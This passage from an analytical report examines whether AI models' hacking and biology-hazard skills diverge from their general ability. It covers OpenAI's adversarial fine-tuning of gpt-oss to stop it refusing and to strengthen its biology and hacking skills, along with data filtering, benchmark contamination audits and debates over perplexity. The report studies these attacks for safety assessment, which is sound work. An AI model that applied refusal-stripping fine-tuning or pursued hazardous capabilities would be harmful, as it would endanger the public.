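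OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) suggests that longer reasoning helps much more on some tasks than on others. Raising the larger open-weight model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on a 2025 mathematics contest from 50.4% to 92.5%, and on GPQA Diamond's science questions from 67.1% to 80.1%. Its score on HealthBench, a test of realistic conversations about health, rose only from 53.0% to 57.6%, although it had plenty of room to rise further. These results compare two settings of one trained model, so they are only indirect evidence about training, and health advice differs from laboratory work.

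### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous

The most direct test of specialised training comes from OpenAI. Before the company released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker with good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train a finished model further but couldn't build one from scratch.

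Researchers used reinforcement learning to make several variants of a nearly final version of the model. One no longer refused harmful requests. A second was also trained on biology material and on searching the web, and a third was trained on 264 capture-the-flag hacking puzzles. The variants share the same pretraining, so differences between them come from the last stage of training or from chance.

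They compared the biology variant with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Expert score | Variant compared with o3 | Variant compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 1 point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
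| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio | Not given | Similar | About 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The variant beat the experts on the long answers but not on either test of faulty protocols. The one-point lead over o3 means little. In the model card, which uses the release version of gpt-oss, OpenAI reports that o3 scored highest on the tacit-knowledge test.

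The biology scores rose substantially during training, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to web use and to the model no longer refusing. The released model scored zero on the long answers because it refused to give any. In the residual formula, most of this gain reflects better elicitation, and a smaller part reflects new biological skill.

The cyber variant improved even less. Wallace and colleagues tested it on professional-level puzzles kept out of training, and its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error. It was three percentage points below o3 in the model card. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. They also tried training on another model's successful solutions and having the model choose between several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four points. They did not test the other open-weight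 models on cyber tasks.

Refusals couldn't explain the low cyber scores, because the original model never refused these tasks. Web access hardly helped, since the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts. The model mostly failed because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints or gave up on promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with security. Better general skill at long computer tasks might therefore have helped it more than additional hacking puzzles.

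Starting from the same base model, specialised training costing up to millions of dollars changed cyber capability by a few points at most. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on code, mathematics and tool use, so the study measures only what a further round of training adds, not the full effect of reinforcement learning on hacking. The training set was also small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. A developer with a stronger base and many more realistic tasks might gain more, as Z.ai tried to do with GLM-5.3.

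The comparison with other open-weight models is also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues gave none of them the extra training. The results therefore understate what an attacker could get out of those models. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations. Its remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published the scores at which it would classify a model as highly capable in biology. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and OpenAI had to approve the published review.

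### Filtered data without a visible gap

The filtering experiments did not show what happens when a filtered text model goes through reasoning reinforcement learning. Gpt-oss is such a model. According to its model card, OpenAI used the filters it had built for GPT-4o to filter the pretraining text for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

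Researchers expected gpt-oss to be somewhat weaker at biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, because biology data had been filtered out of gpt-oss's training set in a way that it had not been for o4-mini. The two models had similar scores on general tests of science and mathematics. After both had been trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general scores predicted, so lowering that prediction because of the filtering would have been wrong.

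This result doesn't contradict the experiments in which filtering worked. Halving a dataset leaves half of it in place, and Roland and colleagues found that a filter achieves little when it misses half of the hazardous text. O4-mini may also have gone through the GPT-4o filter, and if so, the comparison tests only the halving. OpenAI did not train an otherwise identical gpt-oss model without the filter, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the filter removed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the documents that were filtered out might have made the model more dangerous than their reinforcement learning did.

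### A small model specialised in cybersecurity

Cisco began specialising Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning earlier, during pretraining. Its developers continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, a general open-weight model, on 8 billion tokens of cybersecurity text. They then fine-tuned it on about two million examples generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than a quarter of them about security, and finished with reinforcement learning on security, mathematics and following instructions.

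Yang and colleagues compared it with Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B and with Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size. They did not run Qwen3-8B on the general tests. The averages in this table are calculated from their individual scores.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Foundation-Sec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying software flaws | 53.1% | 54.2% | 75.3% |
| Classifying recent software flaws | 47.3% | 46.4% | 70.4% |
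| Identifying attack techniques | 13.2% | 40.8% | 49.1% |
| CyberMetric, security knowledge | 85.1% | 90.3% | 84.3% |
| SecBench, security knowledge | 74.9% | 83.5% | 72.5% |
| Average of ten cyber tests | 60.9% | 67.9% | 71.0% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 69.8% | – | 68.3% |
| MATH, competition problems | 47.9% | – | 43.3% |
| HumanEval, short programs | 82.3% | – | 79.9% |
| Average of nine general tests | 62.8% | – | 63.8% |

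The general average excludes AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. Foundation-Sec scored 37 points higher than Llama on it, a gap that would outweigh the other results in the average.

The specialised model scored ten points higher than Llama in cyber and one point higher in general ability. If a one-point gain in general ability normally comes with a one-point gain in cyber, its cyber residual is about +9. Contamination probably doesn't explain its lead in classifying flaws, because the lead was just as large on entries too recent to be in the training data.

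But the advantage is narrow. Foundation-Sec clearly beat Qwen3-8B at classifying flaws and identifying attack techniques, but lost to it on all four tests of broad security knowledge. A general model can therefore score higher on security knowledge than a specialist of the same size built on a weaker base. None of the ten tests involves breaking into a system, so the +9 shows that training can separate skill at security analysis from general ability, but not whether it can do the same for hacking.

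Reinforcement learning contributed little of the cyber gain. The model averaged 69.3% on the ten cyber tests before that stage and 71.0% after it. On the nine general tests that Yang and colleagues ran both before and after the stage, its average rose by 14.6 points, or by 7.2 points without two reading tests on which it had initially done very badly. In this case reinforcement learning made the cyber residual smaller, even though some of the training tasks were about security.

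### Added ability or better reliability

When a model scores higher after reinforcement learning, it may have learned to do something new, or it may now do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in 5% of its attempts. With 50 independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.95^50 = 92% chance of solving it at least once. If training raises its success rate to 60%, a test that allows one attempt shows a large improvement, although a user willing to try many times could already have obtained a solution from the old model. To separate the two explanations, researchers can give the model many attempts before and after training. If the gap between the old and new models closes as the number of attempts grows, training mainly improved reliability.

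Yang and colleagues' scores from before and after reinforcement learning mostly fit the second explanation. Scores on security knowledge barely changed. The largest gain, from 9.6% to 54.8%, was on HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several documents. The reinforcement learning included no such questions, so the researchers think the low initial score came mainly from poor instruction-following. On HumanEval, which here counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts worked, the score fell from 82.3% to 79.9%. That drop is within the uncertainty, and the reinforcement learning included no programming, so the result is only weak evidence that the method adds no ability.

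Wallace and colleagues estimated how gpt-oss's hacking score would rise with more attempts. They fitted a curve to the share of professional puzzles that the model solves within k attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. The curve reaches 75% after 367 attempts. If this extrapolation is right, the model has some chance of solving most of the puzzles, and its main problem is reliability.

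In biology, by contrast, asking the model each tacit-knowledge question several times and taking its most common answer did not improve the score. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, so the model probably made the remaining ones consistently. This result fits the prediction that reinforcement learning carries over weakly to laboratory knowledge, because more practice at reasoning would not supply a fact that the model never learned.

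Reinforcement learning could turn a harmless model into a dangerous one by making it more reliable, without teaching it any new technique. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps, each of which must succeed the first time. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the attack 3% of the time (0.9^32), while one that succeeds at 98% completes it 52% of the time. Reliability matters less when an attacker can retry freely. Wallace and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to make hundreds of attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but that doing so against a live system would expose the attacker.

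### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Anthropic's red team, describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that is strikingly capable at computer security. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its hacking skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack.

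If this account is right, a developer can produce a dangerous cyber model without intending to. The account also fits the failures in the gpt-oss study, which came mostly from poor time management and tool use. A model that gets better at long programming tasks would make fewer of those mistakes when it attacks a network.

It is harder to say whether one general ability lies behind the improvement, though some evidence suggests so. In its system card, Anthropic reports a striking leap over its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks. Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that scores rose from 80.8% to 93.9% on the software-repair test SWE-bench and from 42.3% to 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematical olympiad. A model trained narrowly on code would be unlikely to improve so much in olympiad mathematics.

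But mathematics and code are the two subjects in which developers can most easily reward correct answers, and both scores would also rise if Anthropic had done much more reinforcement learning in each. Two of the three sources that the account names, coding and autonomous work, are specific skills that a hacker needs. Coding also overlaps with security, because finding out why a program corrupts its memory is both ordinary debugging and the first part of developing many exploits. The model could therefore have had relevant practice even if its training included no security tasks.

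Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored far above the earlier trend on its cyber index. The two companies reached these scores within months of each other, so a training method known only to Anthropic is unlikely to be the cause. But the scores don't show that cyber ability rose more than general ability would predict, since the models' general ability may have jumped as well.

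The account supports strong transfer from coding to exploits, which could reflect either a single general ability or separate skills that overlap. An equally large gain in virology troubleshooting, a field far from code, would favour the single ability. Measuring how much of the hacking skill depended on the coding tasks would still require a copy of the model trained without them.

### Perplexity as a measure of general ability

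Whether a model looks decoupled also depends on which general measure one compares its dangerous skills with. AI companies began to argue about this in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on AI development based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token in a text the model hasn't seen, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

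log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)

A lower value means better prediction. At 0.9, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 41% (e^−0.9), averaged geometrically.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, while prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning bring them out. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Powerful skills in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell below 0.8, though nobody knew in advance that they would appear at that level. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes perplexity as the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ, to be used alongside other evaluations.

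Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that large-scale reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, including scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column in the table below is hypothetical and uses the index's formula to predict scores on an imaginary hacking test with difficulty 145 and slope 0.08, assuming that hacking skill follows the index.

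| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Predicted hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 19% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 45% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 58% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 35% |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equal in loss but 22 points apart in capability. The obvious explanation for the gap is that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

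Pachocki had already conceded part of this. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki as saying that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differed little in pretraining, so OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training.

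The subject of the reinforcement learning matters as well as the amount. Suppose two companies start from the same pretrained model, which scores 130 in every field. One trains its copy on code and software flaws, the other on law and customer service. Both models end up with a general score of 142, but the first scores 148 in cyber and the second 132. Because their pretraining perplexity and general scores are identical, only a cyber test would reveal this 16-point difference.

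Perplexity can also hide the effect of filtering, because it averages over all the text. If virology makes up a thousandth of the test text and filtering raises the loss on that part by 0.5, the overall loss rises by 0.0005, which is a quarter of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

The size of a residual therefore depends on how general capability is measured. A trend fitted to pretraining loss would predict almost the same hacking score for GPT-4o and o3, so nearly everything o3 gained from reinforcement learning would count as decoupling. Most of that gain would count as ordinary progress under a trend fitted to the capability index. The index is the better baseline for judging a finished model, since people use the model after all its training. Perplexity may still be a useful warning about an open-weight model that has had little reinforcement learning, because someone else could bring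 out its latent abilities later.

Outsiders would also struggle to use perplexity to check closed models. They normally cannot access the base model and its probabilities, so they would have to rely on the developer's own figure. Microsoft's AI chief, cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, objects that different companies' figures are not directly comparable. One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.9 and 1.0. This difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

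## Audits of inflated general scores

Filtering, distillation and reinforcement learning can all change a model's dangerous skills. If its published general score is inflated instead (the term c in the residual formula), its general and dangerous capabilities only appear to diverge. Auditors can check for inflation in several ways.

### How a score becomes inflated

*BAITBENCH* (2026) lists several routes to contamination. A developer's software may collect the test itself, a paraphrase that a search for matching text misses, or a dataset that someone else built from the benchmark. A developer can also adapt a model to a private test without training on it, by testing many versions on the same questions and keeping the best.

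Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without training it on leaked questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The comparison covers exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with similar content. This kind of check guards against contamination, but the model still gets a lot of practice at the kind of task Terminal-Bench uses.

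Developers can start tuning a model to benchmarks in pretraining. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps the top 10% of the text. Later in training, developers can buy practice tasks. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) writes that leading American companies pay huge sums for new training environments, which the companies following them, often Chinese, later buy at a steep discount. Lambert expects the followers to keep up on any benchmark that such an environment can imitate.

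Selective reporting inflates a model's average score even if every published score is accurate. Suppose a model's results on 20 benchmarks scatter around its true ability with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the 10 highest scores, the average rises by about 4 points. This affects outsiders who take a general score from the developer's report, but not those who use an index with a fixed list of tests.

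### Writing new questions for an old test

The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) for GSM8k, a public set of school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Scale AI had people write new problems without help from a language model, aiming for the same mix of solution lengths as GSM8k. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. The final set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

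The comparison works only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. People who saw four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, each scored about the same on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on new problems written to match the GSM8k test than on GSM8k itself. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, which is stronger evidence of inflated scores than a drop in a single model. The leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed almost no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop more. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, so memorised questions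 probably explain part of the inflation but not all of it.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for just one model. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has seen the test. If so, contamination does not always inflate scores. Overfitted models could also solve new problems. Phi-2's score, for example, dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of them.

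A rewritten test can miss targeted tuning because the new questions closely resemble the old ones. A model trained on a million school word problems will do well on both versions.

### Giving every model the same practice

Auditors can measure the effect of targeted tuning by giving every model the same practice before comparing them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) applied this method to 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe pretraining practices that resemble test preparation. For equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU's exam questions and 19 points higher on GSM8k. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU, or 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8k.

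They also ran the experiment in reverse, giving this practice to only some copies of the older models and then giving further practice to all of the copies.

| Comparison | Lead on MMLU | Lead on GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer over older models, after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
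| The same two groups, after further practice for both | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

Practice alone could therefore create a lead like that of the newer models, and equal practice removed it. The ranking of model families also changed. Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia as released, but the three followed similar trends after equal practice.

Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the newer models' lead. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no lead in the cloze format, which presents each answer separately. They led by 11 or 12 points when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the same questions in multiple-choice format. The newer models had become better at multiple choice without necessarily knowing more.

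This matters for hazard tests too, since WMDP also uses multiple choice. A developer that tunes a model towards MMLU may also raise its WMDP score, which would leave its WMDP residual near zero. The same model would have a negative residual on a long hacking task, where practice at multiple choice doesn't help.

One objection to this design is that 600,000 mathematics examples may teach mathematics as well as familiarity with the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used far less outside information. They trained each model by reinforcement learning on one solved example, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. In published results, several fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the original by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost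 disappeared once all the models had received the same training. In a separate check, models trained on half the questions did nearly as well on the other half, so they had not simply memorised answers.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger teacher's outputs, kept its lead after the same practice. Distillation therefore seems to have added some real ability, so not all of a student's general gain should be counted as inflation.

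An adjusted score is arguably the better measure of an open-weight model's danger, because someone who wants to misuse the model can fine-tune it too. But this audit changes the model's parameters, so outsiders cannot run it on a closed model they can only reach through an interface.

### Months of lag on public and private tests

Comparing public tests with private ones works for both open-weight and closed models. In 2026, researchers used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones to measure how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models. They set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3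 months.

The method produced about 110 usable data points. Open-weight models now trail by roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The researchers suggest that open-weight developers fail to filter out all benchmark data, train towards the tests, or both.

The difference of about four months equals roughly 6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out about 14 months apart. If the whole difference came from inflation, the public scores of open-weight models would be about 6 points too high relative to those of closed models.

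Several problems make this estimate uncertain:

- The public and private benchmarks test different skills. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, which had the largest lag, are private, so some of the difference may come from the subject.
- Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret. A faulty set-up there can lower scores and exaggerate the lag on private tests.
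- Some private tests are not fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and testers have sent ARC-AGI puzzles to closed models through their developers' interfaces. Either could inflate closed models' scores and, again, exaggerate the lag.
- Few benchmarks cover every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which data points to keep, and the researchers restored some that it had excluded.
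- Many of the public scores, especially from 2023 and 2024, come from developers themselves.

Developers can also tune models for the kinds of task that private benchmarks use, in which case even the lag measured on those benchmarks would understate the true lag. The researchers suspect that the lag in real work is larger still, though they call this speculation.

### DeepSeek's results and CAISI's

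CAISI, a government institute, compared DeepSeek's choice of tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro with its own. DeepSeek's technical report put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In May 2026, CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its nine benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop any after seeing the results. The six outside mathematics are shown below.

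| Benchmark | Questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience, science problems | Public | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | Public | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | Public | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking puzzles | Public | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | Private | 60% | 44% | −16 |
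| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 63% | 46% | −17 |

"Semi-private" means a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles. DeepSeek's model did worst on the two held-out tests, as one would expect if its public scores were inflated. The closest comparison is in software, where the difference was 5 points on the public test and 16 on the private one. But the model was also 14 points behind on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so it may just be weaker at hacking. That would be real decoupling rather than inflation.

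CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the six-month disagreement. But the comparison can't show how much of the disagreement comes from contamination, targeted tuning or selective reporting, because DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's differ in subject as well as in who chose them and who could see the questions.

Brand and Lambert (2026) criticize CAISI's choice of tests in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attributing the large gap to just three benchmarks: the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the puzzles, keeps PortBench private, and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The scoring difference probably matters least, since CAISI scored every model the same way. Brand and Lambert also note that Epoch AI's index shows a gap of only three to seven months since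 R1.

Brand and Lambert also object to the test set-up. CAISI gave every model simple tools and a fixed token budget, not the coding programs that developers train their models to use. Better elicitation might raise the scores of models on both sides, so it could narrow or widen the gap. Brand thinks open-weight models are close to closed ones in real performance, while Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead.

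The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own, and notes that the Artificial Analysis index shows a steady gap between American and Chinese models where CAISI shows a widening one. Fixing the tests in advance doesn't answer the charge of bias, because an institute can favour one side when it chooses the tests. The steady gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lambert uses the index's tests as examples of what developers can imitate in training, so the gap could stay steady on those tests while it grows on unfamiliar tasks.

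The choice of general score can change whether DeepSeek V4 Pro looks better or worse at hacking than its general ability predicts. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. DeepSeek's results suggest that the model's general ability is two months behind the frontier, which would put its hacking skill three months below what is expected. If its general ability is eight months behind instead, its hacking skill is three months above what is expected.

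This calculation is approximate, because CAISI's overall score includes hacking and the two institutes used different tests. AISI also found that the model did worse on a long simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not the strongest hacking model at the time. AISI says its set-up probably slightly understates the capabilities of open-weight models.

### Contaminated hazard tests

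Contamination of a hazard test raises the residual instead of lowering it. If c_D is the inflation of the dangerous-capability score, the formula becomes

residual = k − bc + c_D + error.

Suppose a model's true ability is 144 in both general and dangerous skills, and contamination raises both published scores to 150. With b = 1, the two 6-point errors cancel, so the residual is zero and the model looks normal for its general score. If only the hazard test had leaked, the residual would be +6 and the model would look unusually dangerous.

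WMDP's questions have been public since 2024, so a model's training data may include them. No published audit appears to have rewritten WMDP, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM8k, or to have checked whether models remember its answers. CAISI describes ExploitBench and its own CTF-Archive as public too. ExploitBench already gives the model the patch for each flaw, so seeing the patch in training would help little, but seeing a published working attack on the same flaw would help much more.

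Developers are less likely to tune models deliberately for biology hazard tests than for general tests, since few customers choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens. But companies do compete on hacking skill, which is useful for defence, and may train on tasks that resemble the public cyber tests. A positive cyber residual on public tests alone is therefore weak evidence of unusual hacking ability.

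### When general tests become too easy

Saturation, when most models score near 100% on a test, is the opposite problem to inflation because it hides real differences. If two models have abilities of 150 and 160 on the Epoch scale, and a test has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 120, they should score 95.3% and 98.2%, a difference of less than two problems on a 55-problem contest. If the test's difficulty is 155 instead, they should score 38% and 62%.

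When a benchmark is saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models, an outsider who used only that benchmark would treat two such models as equal. If one is more capable overall, it would then do better on a hard hacking test and seem to have a special talent for hacking. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could differ in this way, since both scored about 91% on GPQA Diamond. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

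That paper tries to get more information from existing tests, whereas the usual remedy is to write harder ones. It selects tasks that the three strongest earlier models all solved, and keeps only the newer models' correct solutions. A language model then compares pairs of these solutions, and the paper uses its judgements to predict how well each newer model will do on harder tasks. Across 16 models, the mean squared error of these predictions was about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. The saturated scores are a weak baseline, though, because when they don't differ between models, the best prediction they allow is the same average for every model.

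The comparison worked consistently in hacking and coding, but less reliably in mathematics and science. In hacking, the error roughly quadrupled when the researchers removed either the models' reasoning or their use of tools. Developers of closed models often hide the reasoning, so the method would be less useful to outsiders studying those models. The method also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, because earlier models had solved tasks differently. A new training recipe can therefore cause errors in this method, just as it can in a trend based on general scores.

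### Audits of closed models, and the question of intent

Closed models have inflated scores too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a way to test them through an interface. For each task in the benchmark, GPT-5 received the description and the official solution, then tried different prompts over 15 turns to get another model to reproduce details it hadn't been given. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some task descriptions or solutions from memory.

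Faulty tasks gave further evidence of inflated scores. Of the 500 tasks, engineers reviewed 138 that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many required details that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the automated checks required an "edit_only" parameter, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew of this parameter from a later version of the software.

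The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge should struggle to score much above 84%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reportedly scored 93.9%, so it must have passed dozens of the flawed tasks. It may have memorized the solutions or guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, and in either case part of its large gain on this benchmark may not reflect better programming.

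OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test's tasks were also broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks accept incomplete solutions and others reject correct ones, so the errors can raise or lower a score.

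None of these audits can establish that a developer meant to inflate its scores. A model may reproduce a test question because the developer deliberately trained it on the test, because its training data happened to include a copy from the web, or because its teacher model was trained on the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and doubt that anyone can reliably detect it. Clark's suspicion about Kimi K3 rests on an impression that the model was brittle, not on an audit.

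Lambert thinks Chinese open-weight developers want to appear close behind the best closed models, and presumes that they focus slightly more on benchmarks as a result. But Lambert rejects the idea that overfitting alone explains their results, and considers the models genuinely strong.

Auditors have not examined open-weight and closed models equally. Equal-practice audits cover only models with available weights. OpenAI's memory test covered three closed models and no open-weight ones, and it didn't estimate how many points each model had gained. CAISI ran American models on the same tests as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it compared its results with the developer's published ones only for DeepSeek. It later checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, and found that the model scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

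Test questions are also harder to keep private from developers of closed models. A tester can run an open-weight model on its own computers, as CAISI does, but testing a closed model means sending the questions to computers that someone else controls. Zhang and colleagues assumed that companies would not train on questions received this way, but held back some extra problems in case they did.

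## Evaluations of released models with similar general scores

Government institutes and private companies have run many released models on the same tests of general ability and hacking. Readers can use these results to find two models with similar general scores and compare their hacking scores. Unlike most of the training experiments, these comparisons cover models that people use. But two released models usually differ in almost every part of their training recipes, so a comparison can show a gap in hacking ability without showing what caused it.

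### Pairs from CAISI's tables

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 tie on GPQA Diamond's science questions but are 17 points apart on ExploitBench. CAISI also tested both models on software engineering, where Opus 4.8 was well ahead.

Percentage scores are hard to compare across tests because a model that already scores 91% has little room to improve. Odds of success are easier to compare because, under CAISI's scoring formula, a given advantage in ability multiplies them by the same factor on every task. On the private software test PortBench, Opus 4.8's odds are 60.7 to 39.3, or 1.54, and GLM-5.2's are 41.7 to 58.3, or 0.72, a ratio of about 2.2. The ratios below are approximate because average scores follow the formula only roughly when tasks differ in difficulty.

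| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 0.9 |
| FrontierScience, science problems | 74.5% | 79.5% | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 75.3% | 87.1% | 2.2 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 2.2 |
| CTF-Archive, hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 1.4 |
| ExploitBench, writing exploits | 21.4% | 38.1% | 2.3 |

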